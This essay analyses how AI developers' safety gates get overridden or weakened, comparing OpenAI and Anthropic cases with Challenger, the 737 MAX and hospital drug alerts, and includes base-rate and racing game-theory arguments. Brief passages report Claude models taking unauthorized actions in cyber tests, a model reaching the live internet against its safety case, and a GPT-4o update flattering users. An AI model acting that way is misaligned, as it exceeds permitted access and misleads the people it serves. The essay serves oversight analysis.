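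Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, at first told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored". No serious harm from the tests has come to light, but the review was not binding if one of its two founders could skip it without consequences.

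A second dispute about the same board concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said the model did not need the board's review. Murati checked with the top lawyer, who did not back this up. Altman may have misunderstood the advice or misreported it, and the published summary of WilmerHale's review of his dismissal doesn't settle the matter. It was reasonable to ask whether the model needed review, because developers constantly adjust their models and can't treat each adjustment as a new release. But an executive who can decide that a model doesn't need review can bypass the board without overriding it.

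In the spring of 2024, OpenAI kept the safety gate for GPT-4o but rushed the testing. Its leaders had set a launch date in May. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reported that some safety staff felt pressure to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, citing three people familiar with the work. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. A member of the team responsible told reporters that it had completed every test, but on a compressed schedule that was "just not the best way to do it", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

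When GPT‑4o launched, OpenAI still had its old rule against releasing models that scored above "medium" for risk. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated the model medium overall, so on the company's own evidence nobody overrode the rule. OpenAI published that evidence on August 8, almost three months after the launch. The rating may well have been right, but a pass is less trustworthy when testing is hurried, because a hurried test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to show one that doesn't exist.

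The complaint resurfaced a year later, in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported, citing eight people, that OpenAI had given testers only a few days to check its latest models. The Indian business site Storyboard18 relayed the report shortly before o3 was released. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was striking a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

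Later that month OpenAI had a clearer failure, which it described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before an update to GPT-4o, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI launched it on April 25. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and called the launch the wrong decision. No gate had blocked the update, because OpenAI had no test for flattery and the testers' concerns could not stop a release. OpenAI promised to let such concerns block future launches, even when the metrics look good.

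The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did more damage than any of these episodes. It came after executives had reportedly put the testing schedule ahead of two employees' warnings. None of these accounts describes a named leader who saw that a model had failed its gate and approved its release anyway.

| Case | Safeguard | Who set it aside, or could not | What they knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
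| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers' 53°F limit, and a launch constraint | Thiokol's managers dropped the limit under pressure from NASA; Mulloy waived the constraint | The engineers' objections, but no firm numbers | Seven deaths |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Emergency cooling and automatic shutdowns | Operators, mostly with permission | Little about the reactor's design flaws | 30 deaths within weeks, and later cancers |
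| Tempe, 2018 | Volvo's emergency braking | Uber, as a standing design choice | That its own software was unfinished | One death |
| Warsaw, 1993 | Lock on reversers and spoilers | Pilots had no override | That they were on the runway | Two deaths |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | MCAS | Pilots had switches, but too little information or time | Little on the first flight, more on the second | 346 deaths |
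| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Satellite alarm | Petrov judged it false | Reasons for doubt, but no proof | No retaliation |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Joint safety board | Microsoft went ahead without clearance | That OpenAI had reportedly advised against it | No known serious harm |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Joint safety board | Altman reportedly said that no review was necessary | Disputed | No known serious harm |
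| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risk | Leaders set a date that compressed the tests | That testing had not begun when they planned the party | The model passed |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers' opinions | OpenAI launched despite their unease | Good scores and a popular trial | Withdrawal began after three days |

### Why disasters can't give the rate

Most of the overrides in this table ended badly, but that doesn't show that overrides usually do, because investigators rarely study an override that did no harm. The Rogers Commission, for example, examined Mulloy's six earlier waivers only because the crew of the next flight died.

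Suppose that a share h of all overrides ends in serious harm. Investigators examine every one of those, but only a share s of the harmless ones. Among the overrides that they examine, the share that ended in harm is then

h / (h + (1−h)s).

If 1% of overrides do harm, and investigators look into all of those but only 1% of the harmless ones, about 50% of the cases on record will be harmful. If they look into only one harmless override in a thousand, the figure rises to 91%, although the true rate of harm is still 1%. Nobody can work out the true rate from the record without knowing what share of harmless overrides were investigated, and nobody outside AI companies knows that share for the companies' overrides.

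Knowing how many accidents involved an override doesn't help much in judging the risk of overriding, unless we also know how often people override safeguards without an accident. Suppose inquiries found an override in 15 of 20 accidents. If people override the safeguard in 75% of all operations, overriding added no risk, since 15 is the number we would expect anyway. If they do so in only 5% of operations, the accident rate with an override was about 57 times the rate without one.

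Challenger is unusual because the record also includes the harmless overrides, six earlier flights that launched with the constraint waived and returned safely. Those flights are weak evidence that waiving it was safe. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been a 53% chance that all six returned. One loss in seven flights isn't a fair estimate of the danger either, because the joint that failed was not the one the constraint covered. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal trip, and that record must have looked reassuring too.

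The bias also favors overrides. Petrov is famous because he was right. If a similar officer had dismissed a real attack, few people might have survived to study the mistake. Gates that worked are also nearly invisible, because when a developer holds back a model, nobody can prove that it would have caused a disaster. AI cases reach the public mostly through unhappy employees, former directors and lawsuits, so they over-represent companies whose staff talk to reporters. A firm with no such stories may be careful, or it may just be better at keeping secrets.

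### Who overrode, and how

The cases are better evidence of how people get around a safeguard. They seldom overrode it openly at the last moment. Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation, so NASA saw a contractor in favor of the launch. Chernobyl's chief engineer had given permission in advance, and Uber had built the decision into its software. Microsoft reportedly bypassed the review, and OpenAI's leaders chose a release date that left little time for tests. A rule against releasing a model after a failed verdict would have stopped none of these, because no failed verdict was in force when the work went ahead. Mulloy's waivers are the exception. They were formal and repeated, but his superiors did not know about them.

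The booster managers' superiors might have stopped the Challenger launch. The launch director testified that he would not have gone ahead below 53°F if he had known of the engineers' concern. Automatically copying each waiver to someone outside the booster project would have taken almost no effort, and an AI company could send its waivers to its board in the same way.

The Challenger launch is also evidence against relying only on a second party's approval. Hardy would not launch without Thiokol's agreement, and Thiokol's managers gave it largely because NASA wanted it. Each could tell itself that the other had endorsed the decision. Thiokol was outside NASA but depended on it for business, much as a testing firm might depend on the AI developer that hires it.

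The people with the best case for overriding a safeguard had evidence the automatic system lacked. The pilots at Warsaw could feel the runway, and Petrov knew how a real attack would probably look. All of them were also trying to prevent immediate harm, and the pilots had only seconds or minutes. An executive who wants to release a blocked model is rarely in that position, because most of what they know about the model comes from the same tests it failed.

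The Warsaw case comes closest to an argument for releasing a blocked model, because the lock prevented an action that would have made people safer. A gate could do the same by blocking a model that hospitals needed during an attack. Even then, the 737 MAX suggests that a second check is a better first remedy than a general override. Boeing made the system check a second sensor. Similarly, a developer that suspects a false block can have the same danger tested in a different way, preferably by people who had no part in the first test.

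## How accurate the gates are and how often overrides get used

Before a developer decides that a gate has wrongly blocked a safe model, it needs to know roughly how often the gate's blocks are wrong. When dangerous models are rare, most of the alarms will be false even if the test is fairly good.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of models are dangerous, and a gate catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models, or about 8%, are dangerous.

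In general, if a share d of models is dangerous and the gate flags a share s of the dangerous models and a share f of the safe ones, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

p = ds / (ds + (1−d)f).

Cutting the share of safe models flagged from 10% to 1% leaves 99 false alarms beside the 90 true ones, which raises the share of flags that are correct to about 48%. Catching more of the dangerous models barely raises that share. If a gate caught all of them but still flagged 10% of the safe ones, only 9% of its flags would be correct.

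In the earlier example, whether one person should be able to override a gate depended on this same p. With that example's made-up losses, and an override holder who approves 20% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, the override is worth having only if p is below about 17%.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Share of safe models wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Does the override pay? |
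|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 8% | Yes |
| 1% | 1% | 48% | No |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | No |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | No |

An inaccurate gate therefore needs an override more than an accurate one. But the test is the same in the first and third rows, and alarms in the third are six times as likely to be true because more of the models are dangerous. If models become more dangerous as they become more capable, staff who rightly learned to distrust a gate early on will keep distrusting it after its alarms have become worth obeying.

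Reviewers quickly learn to distrust the alarms. Someone who reviews alarms from the gate in the first row has a 42% chance of seeing ten false alarms in a row, compared with about 0.2% for the gate in the second row. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm from the first gate would save a lot of work and be right eleven times out of twelve.

AI developers have much worse data than hospitals and can't easily put real figures into this formula. A company that holds back a flagged model never learns whether the model would have done harm. With six releases a year, even the worst gate in the table would produce a false alarm less than once a year.

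### Prescribing alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software checks the order for allergies, risky combinations and wrong doses, and shows a warning that the doctor can usually dismiss. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 observational studies of these warnings. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians who compared patients' charts with guidelines, judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate varied most for drug interaction warnings, from 0% to 95%. Each study used its own criteria, which probably explains some of the variation.

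A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a retrospective study of 382 alerts, only 7.3% were clinically relevant, close to the 8% in the first row of the table. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may have been higher overall. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers picked the 62 heaviest overriders in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, and still judged 68.2% of their overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

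But doctors can be right about most alerts and still dismiss most of the real ones. In one intensive care study from the review by Poly and colleagues, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. The inappropriate overrides made up about 10% of all alerts, while doctors heeded 7%. Even if every alert they heeded was real, they dismissed about 60% of the real ones. Only five of the review's 23 studies looked at harm, and all five reported more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

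More recent override rates are no lower. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff dismissed 98% of 850,672 medication alerts from 2023. Labeling an alert as grave doesn't seem to help much. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a retrospective study of a large teaching hospital, found that prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021. One combination of blood thinners accounted for half of them, so improving one rule might have removed much of the burden.

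*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook the real ones. Better-targeted alerts seem to avoid this. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to clear these drugs. Between 2020 and 2024, prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40%. In 845 of the 882 overrides, the patient had taken such a painkiller before. For other patients, the override rate was about 4%. Prescribers were evidently using what they knew about the patient, although earlier use without apparent harm is weak evidence that a drug is safe.

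### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used interviews and NASA's records to study how that kind of evidence built up at the agency. She argued that the shuttle's managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. When an O-ring first came back damaged in 1981, the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers studied the ring, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and accepted that too.

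Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. A group comes to accept, through its own official procedures, what it would once have called a failure. By the time Challenger's managers were waiving the launch constraint, they had years of paperwork that made the damage look tolerable.

Fewer false alarms would help a tired doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it. But the engineers Vaughan studied examined each case carefully and still reached the wrong conclusion. They needed someone to compare the latest damage with the original design rather than with the previous flight.

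Her evidence is a detailed reconstruction of one organization, so it can't show how often this happens. But the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA had similarly grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank and striking the shuttle.

The hospital figures don't apply well to AI releases. A doctor may dismiss dozens of alerts in a shift, but the leaders of an AI company see only a handful of verdicts a year, each with a long report and days or weeks of argument. Fatigue is a more realistic danger for the engineers who respond to pages from monitoring systems during training runs. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works only if those engineers take each page seriously, which will be hard if most are false alarms.

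Vaughan's account applies better to AI, because normalization doesn't require many decisions. Challenger's last flight was only the 25th of the shuttle program, and NASA had flown nine missions the year before. NASA's engineers could recover the boosters and see how badly the O-rings had burned, but an AI developer may get no sign that a release came close to disaster. It also builds a new model each time, so the last model's good record is even weaker evidence about the next.

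### A threshold without a meter

Prescribing alerts follow a fixed rule, but some AI gates depend on judgments on which well-informed people can reasonably disagree. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best-documented example.

Under version 3.4 of its scaling policy, Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company might "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. The normal rate is the pace of progress without significant help from AI, and Anthropic can only estimate it because its researchers now use AI every day. If that rate were a ninefold gain in effective compute each year, doubling it would mean roughly an 81-fold gain each year.

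By February 2026, Anthropic had already admitted that it was getting harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had crossed the earlier version of this threshold. Its Risk Report that month relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

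Anthropic then reworded the threshold twice. In April it explained that it meant a doubling in AI progress, not researcher productivity. In July it excluded the case where AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors keep overall progress steady or slowing. Its reason was that the threshold should capture the start of self-reinforcing improvement, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize".

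Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. The public version acknowledged a significant speedup of the company's research from AI, but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

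METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the evaluators also thought the public report understated the acceleration. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

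Nobody could measure the difference between 1.97 and 2. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put recent progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff also subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup by October. Whoever chose between "about two" and "less than two" in effect decided the gate's result, and the tests were too imprecise to show whether that choice was wrong.

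The tests are also becoming less useful. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning models score too near the top for the results to distinguish between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

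Outside checks depend heavily on the developer too. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran a few tests, but relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave much deeper access, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other labs go faster.

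On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the filing covers a forecast. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the threshold looked crossed, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

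Relying on judgment made this gate stricter, because a rule that required a measured doubling would have taken effect later. Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. The company did not name the models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions kept METR from sharing some of the forecasts METR had seen.

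### What crossing the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. At that point, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep searchable records of all critical AI development, and systematically check its models' behavior. It also aims to make its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programs combined. It must describe its progress in its Risk Reports.

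Anthropic promises to delay development only under narrow conditions, such as having clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Its policy includes a stricter measure only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Companies would restrict insiders so tightly that even the chief executive would struggle to get around the rules on using models internally.

An outside review is required if a Risk Report on a model that crosses the threshold omits information readers need to judge the risk. It is unclear whether any existing model triggers this requirement, because Anthropic based its November decision on future models and concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

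The declaration may have been easier to make because the consequences were mild. Karnofsky blamed the threat of a pause for the pressure on earlier verdicts. Without that threat, a company has less reason to bias its findings, but the findings also protect people less.

### The amendment of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The timing makes this a harder case. The old text had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

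That month, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, publicly objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It argued that theft by an employee would hardly affect the biological threat, and said that the risk from automated research generally came from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which did not require theft.

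That reasoning may well be correct, but it doesn't explain the timing. Nothing in it depends on events in May, and Anthropic could have made the same change six weeks earlier, when it last amended the policy. If the company found during its final preparations that it couldn't meet the old standard, issuing a waiver with a date for closing the gap would have been more honest, and would have left the standard in place for the next model.

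The July 2026 rewording of the research threshold also came a week before the date on which METR thought the models might already have crossed it. The company declared the threshold met four months later under the narrower wording, so if the change helped it avoid the threshold, it did so only briefly.

A company can also loosen its obligations by writing a second document. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had created a weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended both that framework and the 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

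### Keeping overrides rare

Some hospitals require a reason for each override, but this does little if people can pick one from a menu. In 2020, doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). The two most common reasons, which made up 60% of the total, were that the doctor would monitor the patient or adjust the dose. Recording such a promise helps only if somebody checks that the doctor keeps it. An AI company should need very few overrides, so it can ask the signer for a full explanation of why the failed test was probably wrong and what evidence would change their mind.

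Penalizing or inconveniencing the person who overrides sounds more promising, but the evidence is mixed. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors who wanted to prescribe two drugs that should not be taken together had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed every day. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) found that doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts, or 65.3%, and nearly always gave "others" as their reason. The patients' records showed no resulting harm, so many of the overrides may have been justified. Without figures from before the password system, we can't tell whether it reduced overrides. The system also only inconvenienced doctors, whereas in Lohmann's theory overriding damages the overrider's reputation.

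Stronger barriers change behavior. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a retrospective study of one specialty hospital, compares three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the strength of the alert may not explain all of the difference.

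In a randomized trial, Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause bleeding. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. These delays are a reason to reserve the strictest barriers for the most serious dangers, and to give people a quick way to appeal when a block does harm.

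Later review catches some of the mistakes that get through. At the large teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts, pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. The reviewers could correct a prescription while the patient was still taking the drug, much as a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic must now reassess in each Risk Report whether certain past decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. Reviews can also uncover failures that set off no alarm. ai.rud.is reports that in August the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse.

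When an override expires, somebody has to decide again whether to allow it. Airlines may fly with certain equipment out of order, but American rules typically give them 3, 10 or 120 days to repair it, depending on the item. This shows that deadlines are workable in a safety-conscious industry, though not how many accidents they prevent. A deadline is weak if the same person can renew the override. NASA's booster manager waived his launch constraint one flight at a time, and when each waiver ran out, he issued another. A renewal should need approval from someone more senior or more independent than the person who approved the original.

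Publication has a mixed record. The Canadian and British governments have the power to direct their central banks but must do so publicly, and neither has ever used it, though other features of those laws may explain that. Anthropic published its May 2025 amendment on the day it took effect. Critics noticed within days, but by then the company had little reason to reconsider, and the change stood. If a developer published its override request and the failed result ten days before the release, it would hear objections while it could still act on them.

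## Whether competition defeats a gate whoever controls it

A developer that publishes an override request ten days before a release tells its rivals that its model has failed a test, and they can use the ten days to launch their own. According to the racing argument, it hardly matters whether a company's executives, its board or an outside key-holder controls the override, because any of them will eventually give in to this kind of pressure and allow the release. A company that holds back alone loses customers, researchers and investors to less careful companies.

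Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. It added that a careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research if it stopped alone. But in the July 2026 text of its scaling policy, Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### Two companies and one decision

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that has failed its gate, and each must decide whether to hold or release it. The table gives made-up values for each company's gain, with A's first.

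| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by holding. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held.

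These payoffs are the companies' gains, but the person who holds the override may care about other things. Suppose that person also counts the harm, h, that A's release would do to the public. Releasing is then worth 4 − h if B holds and 1 − h if B releases, while holding is still worth 3 and 0 respectively. In both cases the person should hold if h is greater than 1. An executive paid in shares may put h below 1, and a regulator who would be blamed for a disaster may put it higher. So even in a game that favors the racing argument, competition would lead only some override holders to release. Competition can still hurt the company, which may then try to replace whoever keeps refusing.

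Under the marginal-risk argument, h depends on whether the rival has released. If B's model already gives criminals what they need, A's release may add little. Let h be 2 if A releases alone and 0.5 if B has released too. A's override holder now prefers to hold if B holds (a payoff of 3 against 2) and to release if B releases (0.5 against 0). If B's override holder reasons the same way, the companies can end up both holding or both releasing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Proof that B is holding would be enough to make A hold.

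Verification can help even if both companies care only about the gains in the table. Suppose B will hold for as long as it believes A is holding, and will release at once if it catches A cheating. If B catches A with probability v, cheating is worth

4(1−v) + v = 4 − 3v

to A on average. That is less than the 3 it gets by holding whenever v is above one third. If B needs months to respond, A keeps its advantage in the meantime, and v has to be higher.

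A company can't hide a public release, so rivals can easily check whether a release gate is holding. Training and internal use are easier to hide. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes a June 2026 post in which Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The racing argument is therefore stronger for the gates before training and internal use than for the gate before release. Anthropic said a joint pause would last only if the leading labs took part and showed credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

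Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would have a fair chance of noticing a large secret run. But a rival would be reassured only if those evaluators could report what they saw to someone the rival trusted.

### Staying in the race to make it safer

Some people accept that racing is dangerous and still think a careful company should take part. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, RogerDearnaley illustrated this view with rough numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly, and only about 60% when anyone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

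The comment leaves out what Anthropic's presence does to everyone else. Suppose Anthropic has a chance w of getting there first, and its participation makes the whole race more hurried, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by δ whoever wins. Taking part then gives a chance of

0.6 + 0.2w − δ,

compared with 0.6 for staying out. With one chance in three of winning, taking part is worthwhile only if the extra hurry costs less than about 7 percentage points. Nobody has measured δ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, so he presumably thinks δ is large.

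Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. His account is hard to check, but developers do copy each other's rules. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had influenced its criteria for which dangers to track. However, a company gives up far more by copying a six-month delay than by copying a reporting procedure, and Amodei's recruiting story gives little reason to expect companies to copy such a delay.

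### Rules that mention rivals

Both companies' policies address competition. OpenAI's policy lets it lower its safeguards after a less careful rival's release, as long as it judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. It must also share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

These are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's gives little protection if the rival is reckless. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and the rival scored 10, OpenAI could meet that requirement with 11. Only its judgment about overall risk would stop it from going so low.

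That judgment is easy to get wrong when several companies make it separately. Suppose ten developers each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say it adds no more than two percentage points to the total risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

OpenAI's rivals can also affect its gate without the clause. The framework calls for the Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A careless rival could therefore make an ordinary approval more likely, and OpenAI would not have to announce any adjustment.

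Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, lists situations in which Anthropic promises to be more careful because of what its competitors are doing. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
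| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has adopted a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

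The table has no row for a careless competitor close behind Anthropic, which is the situation people worry about most. In that situation, the appendix would not require Anthropic to delay, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing. If it went ahead partly because rivals posed similar risks, it would have to explain in its Risk Report how its models and protections compared with theirs, and what it had done to warn the public and push for regulation.

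The first two promises are also hard to trigger. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold because of models it expected to build, so it may soon have a highly capable model. But Amodei says the leading American companies are only a few months apart, which makes clear evidence of a long lead unlikely. The second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to keep it from applying. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting the evidence on each, it would get evidence on all five only about 17% of the time.

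I don't think either clause is deceptive, since both companies published their conditions in advance. Conditional restraint also made holding worthwhile in the game, where B held only as long as it believed A was holding. But that strategy works only if each company can see what the other is doing. Without reliable evidence, the clauses give the least careful competitor some of the power to override the gates, and OpenAI's gives it more because it allows existing safeguards to be lowered. OpenAI could narrow its clause by having an outsider confirm the facts about the rival and by restoring the old safeguards once the rival had improved its own.

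### What the companies gave up in 2026

If competition always won, AI companies would not have stopped work or held back models this year. They did so at least five times.

The first was at Anthropic, after Claude models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 adds in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

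eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI's August pause included its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development once the company forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its protections when it had preliminary evidence about Astra, but the framework did not clearly require it to pause while it did so.

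The September pause was closer to compulsory. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but on September 20 a model did. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed and retested the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the wider pause on September 25, and work resumed on October 1. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI abandoned the original run and planned a new one with more alignment work. ChatGPT and the company's paid service for developers kept running, so the pause delayed research but probably reduced sales very little.

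OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best test of the argument that competition defeats a gate whoever controls it, because the company gave up a launch. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. If it meant the bar in its safety framework, then the framework required the delay, and OpenAI's leaders complied even though competitors were already in the market.

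Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on November 30. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

| Restraint | Who decided | Did a written rule require it? | How long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summer pause | Anthropic | Its scaling policy did not | Several weeks | Delayed training and tests |
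| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | Extra safeguards, but not clearly a pause | Two weeks, longer for some work | "Significant cost and delays" to research |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Arguably, because its safeguards had failed | About six days | One abandoned run and lost research time |
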